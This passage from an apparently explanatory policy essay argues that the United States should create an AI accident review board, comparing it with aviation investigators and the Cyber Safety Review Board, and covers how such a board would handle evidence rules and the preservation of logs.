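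Unlike an accident board, the evaluators can see a company's work before anything goes wrong, so they might notice a forgotten alert in time to act on it. But they cannot compel a company to answer, and the company can decline to renew their access. METR's agreement with OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack excluded training and safeguards, which an accident board would examine first. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of these organisations, and he suspects that some still own shares in those companies. This is a good reason not to rely on the evaluators' findings alone, though it does not make those findings wrong.

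The United States set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board could not subpoena anyone, and its members included employees of technology companies, but in 2024 it still published a severe report on Microsoft's security failures. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Congress would need to write an AI board's powers and term of office into law.

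It would also need rules about what evidence can be used in lawsuits. Congress could adapt the military's rules for aircraft accidents. Employees' statements would stay confidential and the board's opinions would stay out of court, but injured people could use the logs and other facts. This would not fully remove Ramakrishnan's worry, because plaintiffs could still demand test results the company produced before the accident.

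An AI board could not investigate every malfunction, so it would have to choose cases that caused serious harm or nearly did. Aviation investigators can usually recover wreckage from a crash, but the evidence of an AI failure may exist only on the developer's servers, where routine deletion could destroy it within weeks. The board would need the power to order a company to preserve its logs on the day of an incident. The company would also have to be keeping those logs before the incident occurred.
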